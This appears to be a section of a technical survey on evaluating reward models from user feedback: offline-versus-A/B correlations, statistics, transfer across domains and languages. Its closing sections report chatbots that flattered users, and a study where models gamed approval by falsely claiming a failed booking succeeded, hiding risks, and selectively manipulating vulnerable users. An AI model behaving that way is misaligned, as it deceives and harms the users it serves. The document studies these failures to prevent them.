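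In a similar comparison at GitHub, ten experiments per phase were too few to establish whether offline scores predict live results. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline test scores with A/B results for 20 versions of a model that suggests code edits, in two phases of ten. In the first phase, versions with a better ratio of accepted to rejected suggestions offline tended to have fewer dismissed suggestions in live use. The correlation was −0.71, with a 95% interval from −0.95 to −0.09. In the second phase it was −0.45, with an interval from −0.92 to +0.34. None of the relationships tested was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and some changed direction between phases.

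The largest public test, from Meta, is described in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026). They studied 489 comparisons between chatbot versions from 27 A/B experiments. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return for a new session within six hours, and averaged its scores over each version's responses to a fixed set of 4,832 prompts. They also built a combined predictor from this score and three other features, including whether the new chatbot's underlying model belonged to a higher, lower or equal capability tier. The combined predictor's correlation with the A/B results was 0.96 on past experiments, some of which they had used to develop it. They then froze the predictor and applied it to two later batches.

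In the table, a predicted change is "right" if the A/B test found a statistically significant change in the same direction, and "opposite" if it found one in the other direction. For the remaining predicted changes, the A/B test found no significant change.

| Experiments | Comparisons | Classifier alone: right / opposite | Combined predictor: right / opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past experiments | 286 | 141 / 8 | 155 / 2 |
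| Next batch | 90 | 0 / 22 | 22 / 0 |
| Following batch | 113 | 24 / 31 | 58 / 0 |

The classifier alone had a good record on past experiments, but it got the direction wrong in all 22 comparisons in the next batch. Each comparison was between models from different tiers. The combined predictor corrected these errors, but the tier alone was enough to give the right direction, so the correction came from knowing which model was more capable rather than from judging the responses better.

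A company comparing two reward models would usually train the same base model with each, so both chatbots would be in the same tier. The following batch included 78 same-tier comparisons, of which 33 showed a significant change. The combined predictor got 25 of these right and the classifier alone got 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither predicted the opposite direction, so the scores were still useful for deciding which versions to test first.

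The choice of test prompts may matter as much as their number. Li and colleagues selected 250 conversations at important moments and had a simulated user continue each for three turns. The classifier predicted A/B results slightly better from these than from single responses to 5,000 prompts. However, they chose this setting using the same experiments they measured it on. In a broader comparison, the benefit of simulated turns was small enough to be due to chance.

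### Testing the trained chatbot on users

The cleanest way to test a new reward model is to train two chatbots with the same starting model, prompts and algorithm, but different reward models. The company then runs an A/B test, assigning users to the two chatbots at random. The two groups should have similar tastes and purposes on average, so a difference in results too large to be chance must come from the chatbots.

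Many A/B tests change several things at once, so they can show that a product improved without showing that its reward model did. Nie and colleagues credit a new image-generation feature with the entire 1.7% rise in engagement breadth in the ninth version of Meta's AI characters. At GitHub, a new model on its own increased dismissed suggestions by 12%. In a separate test that also included changes to how the editor displayed suggestions, dismissals fell by 10%.

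To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, analysts divide it by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The result is called *z*. If there is no real difference, *z* falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time.

Han and colleagues reported that the chatbot with the lower Love weight received 9.7% more hearts than the original. With a baseline rate of 0.1% and one million prompts per group, that is 1,097 hearts against 1,000:

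$$z = \frac{0.001097 - 0.001}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.00105 / 1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 2.1$$

This is just above the threshold, and the 95% interval for the increase runs from 0.7% to 18.7%.

The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Han and colleagues randomly assigned users, not prompts. Someone who sends one heart is probably more likely than average to send another. The groups differ by 97 hearts, and ten enthusiastic users could supply that many. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) warns that ignoring the correlation between one user's sessions makes the results look more precise than they are.

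Statisticians measure this problem with the *design effect*, the factor by which such correlation multiplies the variance. If everyone who sent a heart sent exactly two, the design effect would be about 2. The standard error would grow by a factor of √2, from about 46 hearts to 65, and *z* would fall to 1.5. The interval for the increase would run from −3% to 22%, so the result would no longer be statistically significant. Han and colleagues report the number of prompts but not the number of users, so a design effect of 2 is an assumption. But even a design effect of 1.2 would bring *z* below 1.96.

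The evidence for the 28% increase with the higher Love weight is much stronger. Its *z* is 5.9, and a design effect of 2 would lower it only to about 4.1. But this chatbot said goodbye too often, and the evidence for the one that Han and colleagues preferred is weak.

Analysts with the raw data don't need to assume a design effect. If user *i* sent *Nᵢ* prompts and *Sᵢ* hearts, and *p* is the overall heart rate, the standard error of *p* is approximately

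$$\text{SE}(p) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - pN_i)^2}}{\sum_i N_i}$$

Squaring each user's total gives repeated reactions their proper weight. Five hearts from five people add about 5 to the sum, while five hearts from one person add about 25. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) describes this approach for experiments that randomise users but count smaller units such as page views. Economists usually use cluster-robust variance instead. In *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator* (2021), Deng, Lu and Qin report that the two methods are equivalent.

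Testing many versions also produces false positives. GitHub's team completed A/B tests of 20 versions and reported 12 measures for each. If none of the versions had an effect, about 12 of the 240 results would still look significant at the 5% level. The 10% fall in dismissals was significant on its own but not after a correction for the 12 measures. Choosing the version with the best result also overstates its benefit. If a company tests ten equally good versions and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the apparent winner will look about 3 points better than average through luck alone. Retesting the winner with new users gives a fairer estimate.

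A company could skip the reward model's other tests and learn directly from A/B results, but this would yield few labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2023) proposed using the winner of each A/B test as a preference label for training. By their formulas for test size, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in seven-day retention from 40% to 41% requires about 38,000 users in each group. That test would produce one label, while a paid annotator can compare two responses in minutes.

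### Engagement breadth and depth

Meta judged each version of its AI characters by breadth, the average share of periods in which a user engages, and depth, the average amount of engagement among users who engage at all. Suppose three users engage on seven, two and zero days of a week-long test, and send 70, 8 and 0 messages. Breadth is (7/7 + 2/7 + 0)/3, or 43%, and depth is 78/2, or 39 messages. For each measure, Meta reports the percentage difference between the new version and the old one. It calculates the uncertainty from each user's total, so it doesn't treat one person's messages as independent.

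Depth can be misleading because a new version may change who engages. Suppose 50 people in the control group send 10 messages each. The new version gets the same 500 messages from 50 similar people and also attracts 10 others, who send 4 each. Total messages rise by 8%, but depth falls from 10 to 9. Breadth avoids this problem because it includes everyone in the group, but it counts a day with one message the same as a day with a hundred. Also reporting total messages per assigned user would help show whether depth fell because people sent fewer messages or because lighter users joined in.

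### The failure of version 12

Nie and colleagues adopted a 65% ceiling on reward-model win rates after version 12 of Meta's AI characters had a very high win rate on user prompts but a fall in depth. The table compares each of the eight versions that Meta released to the public with the one before, so readers can check how well the ceiling fits.

| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
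|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

These results don't support a ceiling of exactly 65%. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on user prompts, yet they had the two largest gains in breadth and two of the three largest in depth. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 did so only under the pairwise reward model, which takes both responses as input together. Under that model, the win rate was 64.0% for version 14 and 66.8% for version 12. Nie and colleagues also mention a limit of 70%, which would separate version 12 from the rest, but so would any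 limit between 68.1% and 70.7% chosen after seeing the results.

Across the eight versions, the correlation between the win rate on user prompts and the change in depth is only about 0.1. Without version 12, it rises to about 0.55, so whether the win rate appears to predict depth depends largely on one release.

It is also uncertain whether version 12 actually reduced depth. The 95% interval for the fall runs from about 0.2% to 5.6% and barely excludes zero. If none of the 16 changes in the table were real, there would still be roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would look like a significant fall. It is safer to conclude that version 12 did not produce the large gain its win rate suggested than that it made depth worse.

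The gap between the two win rates may be a better warning than either one alone. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version, though this rule is also based on a single failure. A real improvement should usually appear on both sets of prompts, while a chatbot that exploits the reward model's errors on one kind of conversation may do worse on another.

Li and colleagues' data gives some independent support for distrusting unusually high scores. In the batch where their classifier predicted the wrong direction 22 times, each of those predicted gains was larger than its predictions in at least 90% of earlier comparisons between tiers. In the few earlier cases with scores that high, six of its seven predictions of a change were also in the wrong direction. Their classifier measures something different from Meta's preference model, so these results can't justify a particular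 ceiling. To find one, a company could save several chatbots from the same training run, with win rates of perhaps 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, and test them all on users at the same time.

### Longer tests and other measures

A seven-day test covers weekdays and a weekend, but it can't show whether users tire of a style they enjoyed at first, such as a stock phrase that becomes irritating by the third week. People may also need months to discover that advice was wrong or that they have come to rely on the chatbot too much. Extending a test from three days to seven does little to address this. Li and colleagues found that three-day and seven-day results fell into the same category (a significant rise, a significant fall or neither) in 88% of comparisons, but this doesn't show whether the results would hold at six months.

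A reward model that produces higher early engagement can lead to lower retention. In the 30-day experiment on the Chai app, the reward model with the largest increase in conversation length had the smallest improvement in retention.

A longer *holdout* would reveal more. A company could keep a randomly chosen 2% of users on a chatbot trained without the new reward model for six months and compare them with similar users who received the new one. It should count everyone assigned to either group, including those who left. Otherwise, a chatbot could appear to make people happier just because dissatisfied users stopped using it. The drawback of holdouts is that some users go without improvements for months, and the company still has to give both groups urgent safety fixes.

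More time won't help if the company measures only engagement. Between versions 8 and 14, Meta's AI characters fell from 70.0% to 55.8% on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, while most A/B tests showed rising engagement. Their score on HumanEval, another programming test, was the same in both versions, so the drop wasn't a general loss of coding ability. Few people use AI characters to write code, but such a loss could matter in a general assistant, and engagement might not reveal it.

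Hearts are a particularly poor check on accuracy, because P[Love] could barely distinguish factual responses from non-factual ones. A company can instead sample answers from both groups and have people check them against reliable sources without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. Small samples will miss important changes. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of wrong answers from 5% to 6%, the checkers would need about 8,000 answers from each chatbot.

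User wellbeing also needs its own measure. Li and colleagues state that "engagement is not user welfare" and note that a person may return within six hours because the chatbot was useful or because it failed to help. Someone might come back to continue a successful project or to fix an answer that didn't work. Small A/B tests also favoured the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

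One option is to ask random users in both groups, at the start and again months later, how satisfied they are with their lives, how lonely they feel and whether they use the chatbot more than they would like. Suppose answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points between the groups' averages would take about 6,300 answers from each group, or 63,000 invitations per group if one person in ten replies. The people who reply may also differ from those who don't, especially if the heaviest users are the least willing to answer questions about their usage.

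## Transfer to other tasks, users and languages

Developers often use a reward model on conversations unlike the ones it learned from. The model *transfers* if its scores are still useful there. Most of the feedback may come from casual chat, while the chatbot also has to answer factual questions, solve equations, fix code and refuse dangerous requests. The feedback may also come from a different product's users, or be mostly in English when the chatbot also serves people who write in Hindi.

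Lower accuracy on new material doesn't prove that a model has failed to transfer, because some material is harder to judge. Suppose a reward model is 80% accurate on role-play and 65% accurate on poems. If a model trained on poems manages only 67% on them, training on the wrong material has cost 2 points, not 15. Writing *A* for accuracy on the new material,

$$\text{transfer loss} = A(\text{trained on new material}) - A(\text{trained on old material})$$

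Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one public dataset and tested them on others of the same kind, using three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. Their averages imply a transfer loss of about 5 points for a large model trained on a dataset's original labels. The loss was about one point larger when a smaller reward model supplied the labels instead.

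The team reduced the loss by penalising changes to the large model's internal representations during training, but this didn't always work. One large model trained this way on a helpfulness dataset labelled by a smaller model scored 4.7 points higher than the smaller model on a second helpfulness dataset, but 2.6 points lower on a third. The datasets differ in their prompts, response styles and annotation rules, so the experiment can't show which difference matters most.

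Training a reward model on one subject can also improve its judgement on others. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model trained only on code. On RM-Bench, it scored higher than SkyworkRM-8B, a general-purpose reward model, on code (76.9% against 73.6%), maths (79.9% against 75.0%) and chat (83.0% against 80.6%). Feedback from chat may not help with code, though, because judging code requires close attention to correctness, and people can enjoy a chat without checking whether the answers are right.

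### WildReward on standard benchmarks

In the broadest test of transfer from user feedback, Peng and colleagues compared WildReward, their reward model trained on follow-up messages in WildChat, with eight conventional reward models on four benchmarks. The conventional models were typically trained on large sets of preference pairs. The last column of the table gives the highest score among these eight.

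| Benchmark | What it measures | WildReward-8B | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Choosing the better response in chat, reasoning and safety | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench Easy | Choosing the correct response when it also has the more impressive style | 83.5% | 92.2% |
| RM-Bench Normal | The same when both responses have a similar style | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| RM-Bench Hard | The same when the wrong response has the more impressive style | 69.7% | 62.8% |
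| PPE Human | Predicting people's votes between two chatbots' responses | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE Correctness | Picking correct answers from many responses to questions with checkable answers | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | Choosing the correct response to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward-8B led on two of the seven tests and trailed on five, including the one based on human votes. Its clearest advantage was that a response's style affected its accuracy less. Its accuracy fell by 14 points between the easy and hard levels of RM-Bench, while that of INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best conventional model on RewardBench, fell by 38. Peng and colleagues suggest that WildReward-8B learned to resist style from users' complaints about long answers that were wrong.

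A simpler possible explanation is that WildReward started from Qwen3, a 2025 model, while the conventional models started from older ones. *CodeScaler* reports that SkyworkRM-8B scored 91.8%, 85.5% and 67.0% on the easy, normal and hard levels of RM-Bench. Different teams may run the benchmark slightly differently, but on these figures SkyworkRM-8B almost matches WildReward on the hard level and scores well above it on the other two. WildReward is therefore good evidence that a reward model can learn useful general preferences without preference pairs, but much weaker evidence that user feedback is the better source.

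Its accuracy also varied by subject. On the normal level of RM-Bench, the 4-billion-parameter version was 79.3% accurate on chat, 75.6% on maths and 65.8% on code. One possible reason for the low code score is that Peng and colleagues had removed conversations that required running Python, which probably included many in which users reported that a program had failed. The model's safety score depended heavily on the 572 corrected complaints about refusals.

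### Whether users or the labeller taught WildReward

All of WildReward's training labels passed through gpt-oss-120b, which could judge the chatbot's response when a user's message was unclear. This matters for transfer because most of the benchmarks test correctness. Suppose a user asks for the derivative of a function, gets a wrong answer and replies "OK, next question", giving no sign of having noticed the error. If gpt-oss-120b detects the error and records a rejection, WildReward learns some calculus from gpt-oss-120b, and a reader could wrongly credit the user's feedback for the benchmark result.

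Peng and colleagues don't report how many labels were produced this way. The number may be small, since "neutral" was the default label. They read 100 examples and found little noise, but this doesn't show how many there were, because a label can describe the response correctly without being based on the user's feedback.

A controlled experiment could test whether the transfer comes from users' feedback or from gpt-oss-120b. Researchers would label the same conversations twice, once with the chatbot's response hidden from the labeller and once with the user's follow-up message hidden. They would then train one reward model on each set of labels, using the same starting model and number of examples, and run both on the benchmarks. If the model trained on labels from users' messages matched WildReward, users' feedback would be enough to explain the transfer. If only the model trained on labels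 from responses matched it, most of the transfer would come from gpt-oss-120b.

Hiding the response would make some messages harder to interpret. For example, "No, use the other method" might be a correction or a change of plan. Researchers could have people label a few hundred such messages with the response visible, to measure how much accuracy the labeller loses without it.

### Training a chatbot with WildReward

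Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B with online DPO. For each of 20,000 prompts, the current version of the model wrote eight responses, and the responses WildReward scored highest and lowest became a training pair. The researchers repeated the training with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model from 2024.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained with ArmoRM | Trained with WildReward |
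|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 83.6% | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 49.6% | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| MMLU Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 48.0% | 50.3% | 48.9% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 78.7% | 80.6% | 82.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 55.7% | 57.7% | 63.5% |

The largest gains were on the last two benchmarks, where an AI judge compares open-ended responses. These benchmarks are the closest to ordinary chat, and the judge may share some preferences with the AI model that labelled WildReward's data. When the team collected all the responses before training instead of generating them as the chatbot changed, the average gain across the six benchmarks fell from 4.5 points to 0.5.

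The improvement on MATH-500 is 10 problems out of 500. By the usual test for paired results, a net gain of 10 is statistically significant only if the two chatbots' results differed on at most 26 problems. Two chatbots that each fail about half the problems would probably differ on many more. The gain on GSM8K is too large to dismiss as chance, but training with ArmoRM also produced most of that gain.

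Better maths scores are also weak evidence of what a reward model has learned. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no chatbot training, on 5,000 prompts at a time. They varied the type of prompt and the source of the reward, which was either a program that checked the final answer or a general-purpose reward model.

| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 |
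|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths prompts, answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Chat prompts improved maths almost as much as maths prompts did. Maths prompts improved coding by 24 points, although the answer checker did not evaluate code. Training probably brought out abilities the model already had, and several kinds of reward could do that. Llama 3.1 8B had already had extensive post-training, so it had less to gain this way. Peng and colleagues could measure the effect by repeating their training with random scores, since any remaining gain would not be due to WildReward.

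Training for social chat can also make a chatbot worse at maths and programming. Nie and colleagues compared the seventh version of Meta's AI characters, the last before the public release, with the Llama 70B model they had built it on. It scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0% for the original, and 66.6% on MBPP, the set of basic programming problems, compared with 86.0%. On GSM8K it lost only about 3 points. These losses occurred even though the team had included Llama's general training data to prevent them.

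The two results are compatible. Yin and colleagues started from a model with no chatbot training and used a reward model that may detect correct reasoning. Meta started from a finished general-purpose model and rewarded engaging conversation. But Meta changed the training data as well as the reward, so the losses can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

### Hearts and factual accuracy

Han and colleagues found that P[Love], the model of heart reactions, transferred poorly to questions of fact. This is probably because users send hearts for answers that seem correct, whether or not they are. A user who asks when a museum opens will probably be as pleased with a wrong time as with the right one until they get there. Both answers then get the same label, so collecting more hearts won't help the model distinguish them.

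In live use, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship conversations, which were also where users sent hearts most often in the training data. This pattern is consistent with a reward model that learned the right tone for emotional conversation but little that was useful elsewhere.

Emotional conversations could top a ranking of absolute increases in hearts even if the improvement had transferred equally to every task. If 0.19% of companionship messages receive a heart, a 28% increase adds 53 hearts per 100,000 messages. If 0.01% of coding messages do, the same percentage increase adds 3. Comparing percentage increases would be fairer, but doing so for coding would require far more than the roughly one million prompts each chatbot answered, because a million coding messages would yield only about 100 hearts at that rate.

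The helpfulness scores are better evidence of a problem. Training on P[Love] lowered the average helpfulness score, even though Han and colleagues generally found a positive correlation between Love and helpfulness. Among ordinary responses, the warm ones may also tend to be useful, but a policy trained on P[Love] can learn to be warm without being useful.

### Complaints and well-specified requests

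Liu and colleagues found that what users say in their complaints can help on one benchmark and hurt on another. They took responses that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write replacements, either from the original request alone or with the complaint as a guide. They then trained two small models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to answer the original requests with the new responses, and did not train a reward model.

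The tests used MTBench, which has 80 hand-written two-part questions, and 500 questions from WildBench, which come from the same source as WildChat. WildBench's questions are about five times as long as MTBench's and somewhat more complex. Each cell of the table gives the score without the complaint, then the score with it.

| Source of complaints | Model | MTBench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
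| Chatbot Arena | Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Chatbot Arena | Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised the MTBench score in three of four cases and lowered the WildBench score in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that the complaints may help only with easier tasks, or that training a model to guess at unstated wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely. The second effect would hurt most on WildBench, where users spell out what they want.

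One of their other results favours the second explanation. They used an existing reward model to compare the two kinds of rewritten response. Given both the request and the complaint, it scored the response written with the complaint higher in 48% of Chatbot Arena cases and 44% of WildChat cases. Given only the original request, the figures fell to 19% and 9%. Many of the responses written with the complaint evidently answered a request the user had not yet made, so training on them is like teaching a chatbot to give a vegan recipe to everyone who asks for a pasta recipe.

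The WildChat complaints hurt most on questions from WildChat's own users, so this is not really a failure to transfer to a new group of users. A reward model might avoid the problem if its input included the complaint whenever it scored a response that took the complaint into account.

### From one group of users to another

*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested what a chatbot gains from training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. It fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on equal amounts of data, with a different share from the Arena in each. The rest was a general mix of instructions, maths, code and multilingual data.

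| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on the Arena data more than doubled the win rate on Arena-Hard, which uses prompts from the site's visitors, but did not improve scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. *The Leaderboard Illusion* treats this as a sign of overfitting to the site. But short fine-tuning rarely adds much knowledge, whatever the data, so we would expect a flat MMLU score even if the model had become more useful to everyone. Open-ended questions from another product's users would have been a better test. The experiment also used ordinary imitation training with no reward model, so it shows only that the choice of conversations matters.

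Reward models do better on data from the site where their training votes were collected partly because the prompts are familiar. Of the prompts visitors submitted in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Software developers are also overrepresented among the site's visitors. In a sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A reward model trained on these visitors' votes would have seen few examples involving medieval poetry, and testing it on the next month's votes wouldn't reveal this gap.

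Liu and colleagues also trained the small models directly on positive and negative feedback, using KTO, which allows a rough comparison between the two groups of users. Feedback from WildChat gave better WildBench scores than feedback from Chatbot Arena, at 24.3 against 21.3 for Vicuna and 11.7 against −18.8 for Mistral. WildChat feedback also gave better scores on MTBench, whose questions resemble those on Chatbot Arena, so its advantage may come from being better training data rather than from matching the training users to the test. For Vicuna, neither source raised the WildBench score above the 26.0 it had before training.

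New users may also want a different style. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to a user's stated preference. It collects responses in four styles, uses a language model to write a prompt asking for each style, and checks whether reward models give the matching response a higher score. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent open model, was right in 73% of chat comparisons and 66% of reasoning comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Most users never state their preferences this plainly, so a reward model trained on one group's tastes will probably do worse with another group than these figures suggest.

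### From one language to another

Meta's reward model favoured English responses to Hindi prompts until engineers gave it more Hindi comparisons. The share of the chatbot's responses with unrequested English translations also fell, from 64.4% to 1.1% on a difficult test set. But Nie and colleagues also corrected the chatbot's training examples, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the better reward model.

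An average can hide such a bias. Suppose 4% of a company's test pairs are in Hindi, and the reward model is 70% accurate in every other language but only 40% accurate in Hindi. Its overall accuracy is 68.8%, which looks like an ordinary fluctuation. But 40% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and training on those scores would make the chatbot worse for Hindi speakers.

The mix of languages also changes over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Russian prompts on Chatbot Arena rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a reward model trained on the earliest votes would have seen almost no Russian. WildReward's data contains only English and Chinese, and Peng and colleagues don't report separate results for the two, so its benchmark scores are weak evidence of how it would do in Hindi or Russian.

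Developers can test for the bias by translating a good response and scoring both versions. If a user writes in Hindi and hasn't asked for English, the Hindi version should score higher. Developers should also separately compare good and bad responses that are both in Hindi, because a reward model can learn to favor the right language and still be unable to judge a response's content.

### Testing transfer before relying on it

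An ordinary held-out test contains the same kinds of conversation as the training data, so it can't measure transfer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that a reward model can have high held-out accuracy and still fail systematically on some kinds of prompt or for a minority of raters.

Developers can instead hold out whole domains. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trains models on questions from a Reddit forum about engineering and tests them on questions from one about cooking, or trains them on safety judgements about cybercrime and tests them on violence. A chatbot company could remove every coding conversation from its feedback, train a reward model on the rest and test it on code, then do the same for medicine, role-play and each major language. The transfer loss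 is the gap between that model's performance on the held-out domain and the performance of a model trained with the domain included. The company can still use all its data for the final reward model, since it holds out domains only to measure how well the feedback transfers.

The test labels should come from the best evidence available in each domain. Code could be labeled by whether the program works, and factual answers by whether they agree with a reliable source. If the company used hearts to test P[Love] on factual questions, the model could pass the test by predicting which wrong answers people like.

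Each domain also needs enough test pairs. At around 70% accuracy, 500 pairs give a margin of error of about 4 points, so ten domains need 5,000 pairs for that precision in each. Splitting 500 pairs across ten domains would leave 50 for each and a margin of about 13 points, too wide to distinguish a serious failure from chance.

Developers can reduce a reward model's weight on tasks where it does badly, for example by scaling the weight by how far its accuracy exceeds the 50% expected from guessing. If a reward model is 75% accurate on role-play (25 points above guessing) and 55% accurate on code (5 points above), it would get one-fifth as much weight on coding prompts as on role-play prompts. At 50% or below, it would get none. P[Love] already had its own set of prompts during training, so Meta could have applied such a rule by leaving factual questions out of that set.

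Training in those domains requires a different reward, but using one can lower performance on other tasks. Yin and colleagues trained on an equal mix of maths and chat prompts. Replacing the reward model with an answer checker for the maths half raised the MATH-500 score from 78.6% to 81.0%, but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 54.0% to 46.5%.

Changing the reward model's weight by domain doesn't isolate the domains, because the same network answers every prompt. A chatbot that learns to be effusive in role-play may also become effusive when it answers questions about tax law. Han and colleagues used separate prompts for Love and helpfulness, but the helpfulness score still fell. Developers therefore need to test the trained chatbot in every domain, including those where the reward model had no weight.

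## When users approve of responses that do not serve them

A reward model that predicted approval perfectly could still make a chatbot worse, because people sometimes approve of responses that harm them. Suppose someone plans to quit their job and open a café but has overlooked the cost of a licence. One response praises the plan and another points out the cost. If 90% of people in this position would give the praise a thumbs-up and 60% would give the warning one, an accurate reward model scores the praise higher. A user who approved of the praise learns about the licence months later, but their thumbs-up stays in the training data.

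We can write approval as a sum of two parts:

$$\text{approval} = \text{benefit} + \text{appeal}$$

Appeal is whatever pleases or annoys the user at the moment of rating without affecting how well the response serves them. More ratings, better calibration and fresher data all reduce errors in predicting approval, but they don't separate appeal from how well the response serves the user, because a thumbs-up reflects both combined. The needless goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned from P[Love] were partly due to prediction error, since a more accurate model would have scored unwanted farewells lower.

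*Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 rated Claude interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, probably because many had already expressed regret. The ratings reflected harm mainly when the user had noticed it. These findings are correlations, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful response.

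### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

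For example, suppose the primary reward takes 1 point off a flattering response, and two new signals each add 0.6 points. With only one of the new signals, flattery still lowers the response's score by 0.4 points, but with both, it raises the score by 0.2.

Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update based on the users' response. By Sunday 27 April it could see that this had been a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

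OpenAI's account does not establish how much the thumbs reward contributed. The company called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report more firmly that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs reward, which would be needed to measure the reward's effect. The thumbs reward was probably not the only cause. The version that OpenAI restored dated from March, before this update, and chief executive Sam Altman described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic.

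OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to its testers' impressions, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. In a shorter post the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The problem has outlasted GPT‑4o, and in October 2026 OpenAI was still putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when warranted, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian technology article.

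### Manipulating the few users who reward it

A controlled experiment from the year before the update shows that training on approval can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from language models simulating users. They used KTO, so there was no separate reward model. The table shows what the chatbot learned in each of four settings.

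| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A user who tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
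| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

Every simulated user in these tests rewarded the bad behaviour, which Williams and colleagues considered unrealistic for therapy, so they repeated the therapy tests with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful urges, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from background information in the conversation. It encouraged their urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

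A chatbot rewarded for approval gets the most reward by giving each user the kind of response that user approves of. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals and giving everyone encouragement gets two, but a chatbot that can tell the groups apart gets 100. An A/B test that counted approvals would therefore favour the version that manipulates people. A separate reward model might not help, since it has to learn which users like encouragement to predict their ratings accurately. This differs from poisoning because the two users rate responses honestly.

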